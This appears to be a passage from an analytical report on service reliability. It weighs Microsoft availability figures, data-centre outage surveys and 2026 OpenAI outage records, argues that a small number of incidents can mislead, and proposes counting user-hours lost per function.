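Microsoft's availability figures give some reason for concern. Availability fell to a record low in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to about ten hours without service for every user. The November outage will probably make the last quarter's figure worse. But two poor quarters are not enough to tell whether the underlying risk has changed, because one long outage can determine the figure for a whole quarter.

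Surveys of data centres, by contrast, suggest that outages are becoming less common. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, found that 53% of operators had had an outage in the previous three years, according to CRN. The figure was 78% in 2020 and fell in every later survey. The institute classed 9% of the incidents reported in 2024 as serious or severe, the lowest share it has recorded.

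Those surveys end before any of the outages compared here. In them, an operator with one outage in three years counts the same as an operator with ten, and a short power cut at one company's site counts as much as a failure that stops email on several continents. The surveys could therefore show individual data centres becoming more reliable while faults in widely shared software did more damage.

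Records for AI services are shorter and harder to compare. Pingoru's incident counts for OpenAI and Anthropic include brief faults in single features. A company that adds products or reports problems more openly will post more notices even if each product is as reliable as before.

Looking only at the best-documented incidents can also mislead. OpenAI (2026) described a failure of about 30 minutes on 4 March, when a scheduling system carried out too many queued actions at once. OpenAI had another failure on 2 June, which lasted about two and a quarter hours. According to OpenAI, maintenance at an outside network provider caused errors for 6 hours 42 minutes on 23 July, partly because the provider's automatic defences against attacks set off a second wave of disruption. These three incidents alone suggest that failures were getting longer, but the one on 3 September lasted no more than about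 two and a quarter hours.

A better measure would count the hours each user lost for each function, using the same definition every year. Microsoft's contracts already use user minutes to calculate service credits, so the company could publish such figures for email and Copilot. The figures would show whether people were losing more working time, but not whether each lost hour disrupted their work more as they came to rely on AI assistants.
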